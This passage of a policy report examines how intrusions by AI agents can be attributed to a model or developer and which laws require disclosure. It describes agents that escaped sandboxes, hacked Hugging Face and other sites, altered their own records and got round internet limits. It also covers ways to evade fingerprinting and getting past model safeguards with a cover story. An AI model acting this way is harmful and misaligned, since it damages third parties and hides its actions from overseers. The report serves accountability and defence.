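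In the decoy experiment, changing the harness had much less effect on identification from written text. When Pasquini and colleagues left each of three harnesses out of the training data in turn, accuracy fell by only three or four percentage points, probably because a harness controls how and when an agent can click but has little influence on how a model phrases a sentence. Notes, messages and code comments are therefore more promising evidence for a victim than timing, at least when the harness is unknown.

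A classifier can also do worse when the task changes. The browser classifier's score fell from the seventies to 41% or 50% when it was moved between two sets of Wikipedia questions, and to below 30% when it was moved between Wikipedia and Amazon. Most available recordings of attacking agents come from tests, so a classifier trained on them may do badly on a real intrusion into a different kind of network.

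Operators can disrupt a fingerprint by changing the agent's instructions. Lugoloobi and colleagues told four models to follow the same browsing procedure: one short search, then the results in order, one action at a time. A classifier trained on normal sessions then scored 44%, down from 92%. After retraining on sessions with the new instructions, it scored 96%. Random delays between actions had a similar effect, which retraining also largely reversed. The researchers conclude that neither change is a robust defence against identification, which is correct for a website that sees thousands of visits and can keep retraining. But the victim of a single intrusion doesn't know the operator's instructions and may be unable to reproduce them for retraining, so the 44% score may be more relevant to their case.

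Lying about the model's name is easier still. When Pasquini and colleagues told six models to give a false name, the share of attacks in which the stated name was right fell from 95% to 8%. The text classifier's score fell only from 81% to 77%. Its initial score was high because this test was easier than the main one, with a single goal and training samples that covered all the models and harnesses involved. The small drop is still encouraging, because it suggests that a model told to hide its name can still be recognised by its style.

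The researchers suggest believing a stated name only if it belongs to a model whose writing they have on file. This rule raised overall accuracy from 8% to 79% in the test with false names. It worked because all three false names belonged to models they did not have on file. An attacker who claimed to be a model on file would get past the rule. It would be safer to compare the name with the text every time and treat any mismatch as a warning.

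### Modified models and copies

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, changes its behaviour and may change its fingerprint. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) tested this with an active method that checks which of two words a model prefers after a specially designed prompt. Someone who knew the exact prompts and word pairs could train the fingerprint away completely, but someone who knew only the general approach failed in nearly every case. Keeping the prompts and word pairs secret therefore protects this kind of fingerprint. However, the method requires access to the suspect model, which the victim of an intrusion lacks.

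The BOSSAI operator's models had been modified in an extreme way: somebody had removed their safety training. Neither Pasquini and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues included models of that kind, so it is unclear whether an investigator could still recognise the original model. One of the fourteen models in the browser study was a modified version of a Qwen model, and the classifier recognised it about 90% of the time when the training and test tasks came from the same set. This shows that a modified model can be distinctive, but the study did not include the original Qwen model, so it does not show whether the modified version would be mistaken for the original.

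Developers also train models on the output of other models, a practice called distillation. Oderinwale examined a coding model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and trained on records of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 at work. On a scale where 0 means identical patterns of action and 1 means no overlap, the student and its teacher were 0.25 apart, about half the distance between other pairs. Even so, the student was among the easiest agents to recognise, because it was one of the classifier's options. Without that option, a classifier forced to choose might well have picked Claude, and an investigator relying on that result would have asked Anthropic for logs that did not exist.

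Deliberate imitation could cause the same mistake. Wang and colleagues cite work showing that a provider can train a weaker model to copy another's fingerprint, but they did not test their own method against such copying. The decoy experiment tested only whether agents could hide their names, not whether they could write like another model. An attacker might not need to train a model at all, because it could pass everything the agent writes through a second model before sending it. The victim would then see the second model's style, and the classifier could correctly identify the model that wrote the text but still be wrong about which one planned the attack.

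### Several models, and models without samples

Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that real operations already mix models. This undermines most of the classifiers, which attribute a whole session to a single model. The text classifier in the decoy experiment averages everything an agent writes, so if two models shared a session, the average might resemble a third model. Wang and colleagues say that agents using several models remain untested and suggest looking for the points where one model takes over from another.

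Shared tools make the problem worse. When two models use the same exploit, as they did in the Hugging Face intrusion, dividing the log into stages does not help, because the code has the same origin whichever model runs it.

When a classifier has no reference samples for a model, the best answer it can give is "unknown", and classifiers are not yet good at giving it. Lugoloobi and colleagues removed each of their fourteen models from the training data in turn and tested whether the classifier flagged that model's sessions as unfamiliar. It usually did somewhat better than chance. ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to recognise when it was in the training data, but when it was removed, the classifier did worse than chance on three of the four sets of tasks, so even a distinctive model can be mistaken for another. In the test by Wang and colleagues, LLMmap classified at least 90%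 of samples from models missing from its reference set as coming from known models.

Samples are also scarce for some models on sale. Pasquini and colleagues left out most of the strongest commercial models because safeguards stopped the models from carrying out the attacks. They could include Claude Opus 5 only through a special access programme for security work. An attacker who gets around such safeguards, as GTG-1002 did with a cover story, would be using a model whose attacks few outside researchers have been able to record.

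A developer can run its own models, including unreleased ones, without the usual safeguards, and it has records of how they behaved in earlier tests. If a victim sent its log to several developers, each could compare the intruder's behaviour with that of models nobody else can sample. This would be far more informative than anything the victim could do alone, but the victim would have to rely on each developer to report a match with its own models.

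## Proposals for agents that identify themselves

The fingerprints in those experiments were side effects of how models work. Several groups want agents to carry deliberately added identifiers, much as aircraft carry tail numbers. These work best while an agent runs inside its developer's product. Most of them disappear once the agent acts from someone else's machine, and the developer's records then become better evidence.

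### An ID for every agent

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) is an early and detailed proposal to give each instance of an AI system, roughly each chat session, its own ID. The ID would contain a unique string and could link to information such as past incidents and the IDs of any agents the instance had created. The instance would present its ID to each service it used.

In one example from Chan and colleagues, a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and it creates sub-agents at several AI companies. The phone company stores each sub-agent's ID with its calls. Police trace the IDs back to the original agent and its user, using a warrant to get the AI companies' logs if necessary. Chan and colleagues concede that police might get the same answer by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time.

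An ID is good evidence only if it is hard to fake. Someone could alter an ID on its way to the recipient, invent one and claim that a reputable company issued it, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. According to Chan and colleagues, existing encryption and digital signatures could deal with the first two. To prevent the third, a company would have to bind the ID to each of the agent's outputs.

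*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that the access tokens and API keys agents already use could also help trace an incident. But a stolen key, like those the French-speaking hacktivist used, leads to the wrong person.

### How a signed request works

The most developed system in use is Web Bot Auth, which identifies the service an agent belongs to rather than the individual agent. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current draft. It works like this:

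1. **Create two keys.** The company running the service creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a signature, but anyone with the public key can check one.
2. **Publish the public key.** The company puts it at an address on a domain that it controls.
3. **Sign the request.** The agent's software signs at least the name of the site it is contacting and the address of the public key, along with the time of signing and an expiry time. It can also sign the type of request, the page and a digest of any data it sends.
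4. **Find the key.** The site reads the key's address from the request and fetches the key, or uses a saved copy.
5. **Check the signature.** The site tests it against the request that actually arrived, and checks that it has not expired and that the key belongs to the stated address.

In August 2025, Willison captured a signed request from ChatGPT's agent. The signature covered the site, the type of request, the page and the key's address, and was valid for one hour.

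A valid signature proves that someone with a private key for that address signed those parts of the message. Meunier and Major stress that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. It also does not show that the request is new. If the signature covers only the name of the site, anyone who obtains a copy can reuse it in a different request to the same site until it expires.

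A signature from ChatGPT's agent would lead a victim to OpenAI but not to the customer using the agent. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists the agent as OpenAI's and notes that end users may control it.

Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, now offers something closer to the IDs proposed in 2024. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a "Hashed User ID" lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent without blocking the agent's other users. A victim that had logged such an ID could presumably ask the agent's provider to look it up.

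The victim should also save the public key. Companies replace their keys regularly, and under the draft they should remove expired ones. Researchers attributed the RubyGems flood four months after it happened, and by then a key from May might no longer have been online.

### Who signs, and who checks

Cloudflare proposed the system in May 2025 and began using it that July, according to Rijo's *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (2026). A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, adopted the draft on 1 September 2026 (IETF, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, 2026). It is still a draft, and this version expires in March 2027.

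Several large companies already sign some of their traffic:

- **OpenAI** signs requests from ChatGPT Work's cloud browser. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* says that Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel, which protect or host websites, check the signatures automatically.
- **Google** signs some requests from some of its agents. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* advises sites to keep checking network addresses as well.
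- **Amazon** signs browser traffic from its Bedrock AgentCore service.
- **Meta** began signing around 12 October, though few requests carried a signature by the end of the month, according to Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*.

This is progress for websites that want to recognise ordinary visitors, but it covers few of the agents in the cases so far. OpenAI's cloud browser could not log in to websites at launch. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a research environment, not a product.

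Published address ranges have a similar gap. OpenAI's *IP egress ranges* lists the addresses that ChatGPT integrations and its cloud coding agent use, but has no entry for research. The company also warns that an address identifies its network but not a particular user.

Registries are meant to help sites learn more about an agent. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) proposes a standard card giving an agent's identity, purpose, expected rate of requests and keys. A victim could use such a card to find the company behind a signed request, but not to identify an intruder that sent no signature.

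### Watermarks in an agent's choices

A watermark could identify an agent without a signature. Text watermarks slightly change which words a model chooses. But a victim may see only the agent's actions, so researchers have begun hiding identifiers in those.

*AgentMark* (2026) embeds an identifier in the actions an agent chooses as it plans each step. The method prompts the model for the probability that it will take each available action. Ordinary software would then choose at random according to those probabilities. AgentMark chooses in a way that encodes part of the identifier but leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the agent should work as well as before.

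The log has to contain enough of the agent's choices to recover the identifier. An identifier that distinguishes 1,000 developers needs about 10 bits. A choice between two equally likely actions can carry at most one bit, so the victim would need at least 10 such choices. If the agent picks one action 90% of the time, each choice carries only about 0.47 bits, and the victim would need at least 22.

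The early schemes also break easily. *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* (2026) reports that rewording what the agent observed reduced AgentMark's recovery of the hidden bits to 16.8%, and that renaming a tool disrupted all three earlier schemes it examined. Its own method tolerates rewording but loses about half of each step's capacity, so it would need roughly twice as many actions. The method is also designed to prevent forgery, which the earlier work had not tested. This is essential for attribution, because an intruder who could copy a developer's watermark could very convincingly make an attack look like that developer's.

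These proposals do little to constrain someone running an open-weight model. AgentMark doesn't change the model's files, so the operator can leave it out. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (2026) describes another scheme, ActHook, which puts the watermark in the records used to train an agent. A model trained on those records might keep the watermarked behavior wherever it ran, but the behavior appears only after a trigger, which the victim would have to know and supply.

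### An agent on someone else's machine

An agent could escape its sandbox, take over a machine at a cloud company and use stolen credentials to enter a victim's systems, much as OpenAI's agents did in July.

| Identifier or record | What is left after the agent moves |
|---|---|
| Signature on web requests | Nothing, unless the agent also stole a signing key |
| Published address ranges | The victim sees the cloud company's address |
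| Registry entry | Nothing connects the intruder to it |
| Behavioural watermark | Possibly a pattern in the agent's actions, if the victim logged enough of them |
| Developer's log of outbound traffic | Connections to the cloud company, with times |
| Run identifier | A link from those connections to one test, if every run had its own identifier |
| Planted token | A match, if the agent used or copied the token |

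Meunier and Major say that a site learns nothing about a sender from a missing signature. This is sensible, since most web requests are unsigned, but it means that an intruder can avoid the system by not signing its requests.

A valid signature could mislead the victim. OpenAI describes agents giving a public screenshot service a page that contained their own code. When the service opened the page, the code fetched data from Hugging Face, and the agents read the results from the screenshot. If the service had signed its requests, the valid signature would have identified the company running the service instead of the agents' developer.

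However, services like this may keep useful records. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) examined a website that scans other sites for security threats. They found about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents using it to get around limits on their internet access. The agents also tried three times to hack providers of public data, including an Australian government site. The researchers linked at least some of the activity to groups of agents previously attributed to OpenAI. They also found signs of agents on the site from at least 6 March, two months before the RubyGems flood.

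### What the developer can still look up

The developer's log of outbound traffic survives the move if a separate gateway keeps it, out of the agent's reach.

Such a log may show when the agent connected to the cloud company and how much data it sent, but encryption can hide what it did next. Connections that coincide with the intrusion would suggest that the agent was involved, though many customers may use the same cloud. The cloud company's own records could link the agent's connections to the intrusion.

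Run identifiers would narrow the search to a particular test. OpenAI gave each run its own container, and it says its network controls were meant to reduce several risks, including poor attribution of a model's traffic. But many runs shared one password for the package server by design, so a log entry showing only that password could have come from any of them. Giving each run its own password would be an easy improvement.

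A developer could also plant a unique fake credential in each sandbox. If the credential later appeared in a victim's logs, the developer could trace it to the sandbox. Victims could plant credentials too, and a developer might later find them among an agent's files. Credentials linked Hugging Face to OpenAI in much the same way on 20 July, though by accident.

Planted tokens have two weaknesses. Agents that share files, as OpenAI's did, could carry a token from one run to another, so the token would show where it started but not which agent used it. Agents also sometimes recognise decoys, as happened in the honeypot experiments.

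### Objections to identifying agents

Privacy is a concern because a record of what an agent did may reveal a lot about its user. Chan and colleagues warn that hackers could steal the database linking IDs to accounts, or a government could demand it. They suggest showing different information to different parties, perhaps revealing a user's identity only to the authorities. Meunier and Major recommend that a key represent a company or role and never a particular person.

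That protects users but also limits what a victim can learn. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, says the difficulty of identifying agents was a recurring theme at the IETF's meeting in San Francisco, and asks what identifying them would mean for the people they act for. Hashing a user's ID only partly protects their privacy, because if every site received the same value, sites could match their records and track one person's agent across the web.

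Impersonation is a more serious problem for attribution. Someone who steals a signing key can produce valid signatures, and the draft has no way to revoke a key. The owner can remove it from the published list, but sites may accept it until their saved copies of the list expire. Short expiry times prevent the reuse of old signatures but do not stop a thief who has the key from making new ones. Chan and colleagues therefore advise investigators against relying on an ID alone, partly because innocent users may lack the expertise to show that the system was wrong.

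Small developers could also suffer if sites turned away agents they did not recognise. Meunier and Major respond that anyone can publish a key without arranging it with each site first, and that their draft gives sites no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently. In practice, large intermediaries can still act as gatekeepers. Cloudflare, for example, requires a company to register its keys before its traffic counts as verified. Chan and colleagues want services to remain open to agents without IDs, and suggest issuing IDs automatically, as Let's Encrypt does with the certificates that secure websites.

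The same service could issue IDs to people running open-weight models, but nobody can make an attacker request one. Chan and colleagues reply that services can demand an ID for risky actions, such as large payments. This might work for a bank, but it would do little for a company whose server has an exploitable flaw, because the intruder bypasses the company's checks.

In *Intent, Not Identity*, Reyzelman (2026) argues more broadly that knowing an agent's identity does not tell a site whether to admit it. This is correct, but it is less damaging for attribution, because the agent's identity would still help an investigator after an intrusion.

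### Matching a victim's evidence with developers' records

Much of the surviving evidence is split between the victim and the developer, so a confidential service could compare what each holds. Victims would submit indicators such as stolen credentials, account names and server addresses, and developers would check them against their logs.

No such service seems to be publicly available, although companies may have private arrangements. Chan and colleagues propose something close, in which websites report a misbehaving agent's ID to the company running it, but this works only if the agent has presented an ID. Anthropic and OpenAI have sent information the other way, from developer to possible victims. Anthropic shared indicators after the GTG-1002 campaign, and OpenAI's warnings had reached more than 100 organisations by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows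 as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

A matching service might have helped in July. OpenAI's agents had been posting Hugging Face credentials to their internal message board since 10 July. If, when it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, Hugging Face had submitted the credentials it had revoked, a search of the board might have found a match up to four days before the companies made the connection.

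Neither side would need to hand over its full records. Each could convert its indicators into hashes, which match whenever the original strings match. Hashing is safe for long random credentials, which nobody can guess, but not for IPv4 internet addresses, because a computer can quickly hash all 4.3 billion possible addresses and see which ones match. For those, the service would need private set intersection, a method that reveals only the entries two lists have in common.

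It would also have to avoid false matches. Suppose a victim submits 1,000 indicators to each of ten developers, and each comparison has a one in 10,000 chance of matching by accident. The victim should expect one false match even if none of the developers was involved. Addresses at popular cloud companies will match by accident far more often than credentials, so a match on an address should prompt further inquiry rather than an accusation.

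The hardest part would be trusting a developer that reports no match. Its agents might not have been involved, but it might also have deleted the logs or be unwilling to admit responsibility. To reduce this problem, developers could deposit hashes of selected log entries with an independent body as they record them. The body could then search for a match without asking the developer, though it would still depend on the developer to record the right information.

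## Laws on when a developer must disclose an intrusion

A developer that finds its own agent inside someone else's system usually has evidence the victim doesn't have. As of December 2026, the law mostly lets the developer decide whether to share it. California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face intrusion to the state, and lawyers disagree about whether European law applied. When developers must report an intrusion, they report it to a government agency, usually in confidence. California's law, the EU's AI Act and two bills in Congress do not require developers to tell the victim.

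### Why breach laws miss the developer

Many laws already require companies to disclose that they were hacked, but the duty falls mostly on the company that held the data. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that California has such a rule for hacked companies but no similar public disclosure rule for developers whose models do the hacking. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes the Hacker*, a guide by the law firm Shumaker, explains that Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places the duty on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The controller must notify a regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to endanger people's rights. If the risk to people is high, the controller must also tell the people affected.

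Placing the duty to report on the company that collected the data made sense when intruders were criminals. That company knows whose data it is and how to reach those people, while a criminal would ignore the duty. A developer is an unusual intruder because it has lawyers, a known address and often a full record of what happened.

Laws that rely on the victim to report an intrusion fail when the victim does not notice it, as happened in at least two of Anthropic's cases. Anthropic knew about those intrusions, but the duty to report may have fallen on the victims, which had held the data. Under the GDPR, notice from the developer could start the victim's 72-hour reporting deadline.

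The trigger, exposure of personal data, is also narrow. An agent that steals source code or relays its traffic through a server may expose none, in which case nobody has to report the intrusion. Even a victim that sends notices may not know whose agent was responsible.

If a developer's agent downloads personal data, as Claude Opus 4.7 did, the developer then holds a copy and so might have duties of its own. No court or regulator seems to have tested this argument.

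### California: a high threshold and a confidential report

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

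Four kinds of incident count:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true. The law uses this term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident.
- A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
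- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

An agent could therefore steal a company's entire customer database without triggering any of the first three categories. According to a bill analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, lawmakers amended the bill to limit some categories to incidents that cause actual harm and to cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

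Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold". The site adds that the law did not cover the Anthropic and Meta intrusions or the German wiki either.

The fourth category comes closest to the Hugging Face case. Only this category has an exclusion for evaluations, and it covers only those designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. Snow also spoke 16 days before the outside reviewers reported that some agents had altered their own records. OpenAI could still argue that this did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, so Snow may have been right, but the question is less settled than it seemed at the hearing.

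Even a reported incident would stay out of public view, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. Officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. From January 2027 the office must produce an anonymised, aggregated annual summary, so it should not identify the developer. Members of the public can also file reports, but a victim that cannot identify the developer has little information to include.

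Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the law works. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said, "It’s unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, still listed adequate reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to secure.

### New York: the same idea, with 72 hours

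New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late to apply to any of the 2026 incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments aligned the Act with California's law and gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules.

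For incident reports, New York's RAISE Act differs from California's law mainly in its deadline, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives as 72 hours. A shorter deadline helps only if the incident qualifies, and the similarity between the two laws suggests that few intrusions will. IRMI, an insurance and risk publisher, notes that the state attorney general enforces the Act and that private parties have no right to sue under it. A victim therefore could not use the Act to sue a developer for failing to disclose an intrusion.

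Illinois has also enacted incident reporting for advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### The EU: a duty with an unclear threshold

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines these by their results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The last could matter most for intrusions, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so an agent that took personal data might cause a serious incident even if nobody lost money.

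A code of practice from July 2025 sets firmer deadlines for companies that sign it. They must make a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, and within 15 days of serious harm to property. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025, and Meta refused. The Act's reporting duty applies whether or not a company has signed.

It is less clear whether the Act covers a test inside a company. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model, so on a strict reading the duty to report might depend on the few that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a regulator could argue that OpenAI's test met that description once the agents were on the internet. *The EU AI Act Mandates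 AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

OpenAI's filings do not clarify the threshold. The company filed a report about its agents' posts on the German wiki, though Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required one. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI had filed no formal report about the RubyGems attack, which was more disruptive. If severity decides what a company must report, one would expect a report about RubyGems before one about the wiki. OpenAI may have filed the wiki report as a precaution, or may still have been investigating RubyGems.

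### Two bills in Congress

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have the Secretary of Homeland Security require large developers to be able to shut down their models and to report certain incidents within 15 days. The incidents are sabotage of a shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage, a model concealing its abilities or actions from monitoring, and loss of control. An incident counts only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".

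That exemption could cover most of the intrusions in 2026. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a test whose agents have escaped arguably no longer qualifies. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a developer would probably rely on that phrase. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the sponsors, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, cited the Hugging Face intrusion when they introduced the bill on 23 July. The draft was dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI admitted its role, which may explain why the bill fits the case so badly.

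An earlier draft by Moran, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), fits intrusions by AI agents much better. It would give developers seven days to tell the Secretary of Commerce about a model that tries to get around safeguards or gain unauthorised access to systems, even if the attempt causes no loss. It also covers near misses that would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, when only luck or somebody else prevented the harm. It exempts behaviour that appears solely because a test was designed to produce it, but only if the model is not in live use and the behaviour does not suggest that the model would do the same in live use.

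Both bills would keep the reports from the public. The bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends in early January 2027.

### A worked example: an uninvited visit to a German website

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a large American developer discovers that its agents have been leaving each other notes on a small German website. The agents were taking a web-search test and were supposed to have read-only access to the internet. The site lost no money and no personal data. The developer sells other models in the EU. Suppose also that both bills have become law and cover the model the agents run on.

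| Rule | Does the developer have to report? | What could change the answer | Deadline if a duty arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | The agents deceived the developer's monitors in a way that showed a greater catastrophic risk | 16 March |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably not | Much the same facts as in California | 4 March |
| EU AI Act | Probably not | The agents took users' private data | Without undue delay |
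| GDPR breach rules | No | Exposed personal data, though the duty would normally fall on the site's owner | 72 hours after the owner learned of it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not | The agents were doing ordinary work instead of a test | 16 March |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Probably yes | The test was designed to see whether agents would break this rule | 8 March |

Only Moran's reporting bill would probably require the developer to report the intrusion, because its requirement depends on what the agents tried to do rather than on the damage. The report would go to the Secretary of Commerce, so the site's owner would still not find out. Telling the owner, publishing an account and helping to clean up the site would all be voluntary.

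The example resembles the DSE wiki case. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) also puts that case below the EU's threshold. This supports OpenAI's claim that it had no clear duty to report, although a company can email a site's moderator without being legally required to.

A federal mandate announced in October might also cover the example. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force told the whole industry to "immediately notify and remediate" when incidents occur. The Force was responding to Anthropic's disclosure that Claude had misused government websites. Taken literally, the mandate has no minimum level of harm. But the article doesn't give a legal basis, a penalty, or whom a company must notify, so it is hard to tell whether anyone could enforce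 the mandate.

### Is voluntary disclosure good enough?

Voluntary disclosure can be fast. After identifying their agents, OpenAI took one day to admit its role at Hugging Face and Anthropic took three days to notify the affected organisations, both well within California's 15-day deadline. But the companies chose to publish these cases, whereas OpenAI confirmed its role in the wiki and RubyGems cases only after outsiders had exposed it. A legal deadline would still have allowed both companies to disclose early.

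A better argument for voluntary disclosure is that people are more candid when they don't have to fill in a form that a prosecutor may read. Anthropic, for example, published its transcript of the PyPI attack and later withdrew claims about what its models had believed. A company under a legal duty might disclose the minimum and let its lawyers write it. But prosecutors can use voluntary statements too, and anyone can quote a company's blog post in a lawsuit. A law can protect a mandatory report from such use, so the mandatory report could be more candid.

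Other developers can also learn from public accounts. Anthropic began searching its own records just after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. A confidential report to California's emergency services office would not have prompted that search. This is a good objection to secrecy, but lawmakers could meet it by requiring publication as well as reporting, with a delay if the victim is still vulnerable.

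The main argument for requiring disclosure is that a developer that admits an intrusion can expect lawsuits and investigations it might never face if it stayed silent. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) notes that California now generally bars companies from escaping civil liability solely because an AI acted autonomously. That is fair to victims, but it increases the legal risk of admitting an intrusion. In July, KQED pointed out that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had disclosed no similar events, which did not mean that none had happened, and Meta disclosed one within weeks.

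A legal duty would not fully remove this incentive, because a developer can report only what it has found. SB 53's deadline runs from discovery, so a company can avoid having to report intrusions recorded in its old transcripts by not searching them. OpenAI has suggested part of the remedy. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August the company asked the state to require that models be monitored for incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, during training and testing. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier.

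Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Fortune that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors by raising those competitors' costs, though he accepted that the safeguards might also be necessary. His concern is reasonable, but it applies only if smaller companies have to comply. SB 53 already reserves its strictest requirements for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and lawmakers could apply the same threshold to monitoring.

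Voluntary accounts are also selective, as OpenAI's and Irregular's were. A mandatory report could be just as selective, because the developer would still write it. Requiring a report therefore helps much more if someone other than the developer can check the records.

### Investigators, safe harbours and penalties

OpenAI invited the outside reviewers of the Hugging Face intrusion and set the limits of their work. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, who was running for Congress, told Mission Local that the bill would have covered this incident. An annual audit could easily miss a weekend intrusion, but an auditor with access to OpenAI's records might have asked why the alerts in June did not stop the tests.

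Both bills in Congress would let officials subpoena records and testimony. The Kill Switch Act would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to preserve the model's weights and activity data after an incident that meets the Act's definition. Such an order could settle a dispute over attribution if it came before the developer deleted anything.

To encourage frankness, Moran's reporting bill includes a safe harbour, which limits how a report can be used against the developer. Nobody could use the report as evidence against the developer in court, and no government could use its information to regulate or penalise the developer, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. Victims could still sue using evidence they obtained independently. The agent's original logs would probably not be protected, because the developer did not create them solely for the report.

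A victim in Hugging Face's position in mid-July would first have to know whom to sue, but the document naming the developer would be confidential. Lawmakers could fix this by granting the safe harbour only to developers that also tell the victim promptly.

The penalties for concealment vary widely. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to it. Smaller developers of frontier models have the same duty to report incidents but face no civil penalty under the law. Moran's bill would allow up to $2 million for each day a violation continued, so a 90-day violation could cost $180 million. A company that thought it had a 10% chance of being caught would expect to pay at most about $100,000 for one violation in California and $18 million for a 90-day violation under the bill.

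SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Leaving an intrusion out of the public record might not break this rule, especially if nobody thought the intrusion could have led to a catastrophe.

Employees can also reveal concealed incidents, but SB 53's special protections cover only staff whose work deals with the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger, or that the company has broken the law. Someone who reported the wiki posts might not have qualified. According to the Assembly committee, the amendments also removed contractors from the protections, so Irregular's employees would probably not be covered.

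### Official inquiries into the 2026 incidents

With no clear duty to disclose, officials have mostly turned to consumer protection laws. On 3 August, Iowa's attorney general led a coalition of 15 states that wrote to OpenAI (*Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, Iowa Attorney General, 2026). City & State PA (2026) reports that the states asked the company to preserve records about the pre-release model and how OpenAI discovered the intrusion. These are among the records needed to check the company's account of when it first suspected it was responsible.

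Alabama issued a subpoena on 24 August. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the state is investigating whether OpenAI broke consumer protection law by failing to ensure its products were safe. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has also announced an investigation.

The EU AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2026. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office sent both companies requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The requests concern the Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's first three cases. They are not findings that either company broke the law, and lawyers still dispute whether the EU AI Act applies.

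The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Curi reports that each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The request for marketing material suggests the FTC might argue that a company promoted its models as safe without disclosing what the models had done. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

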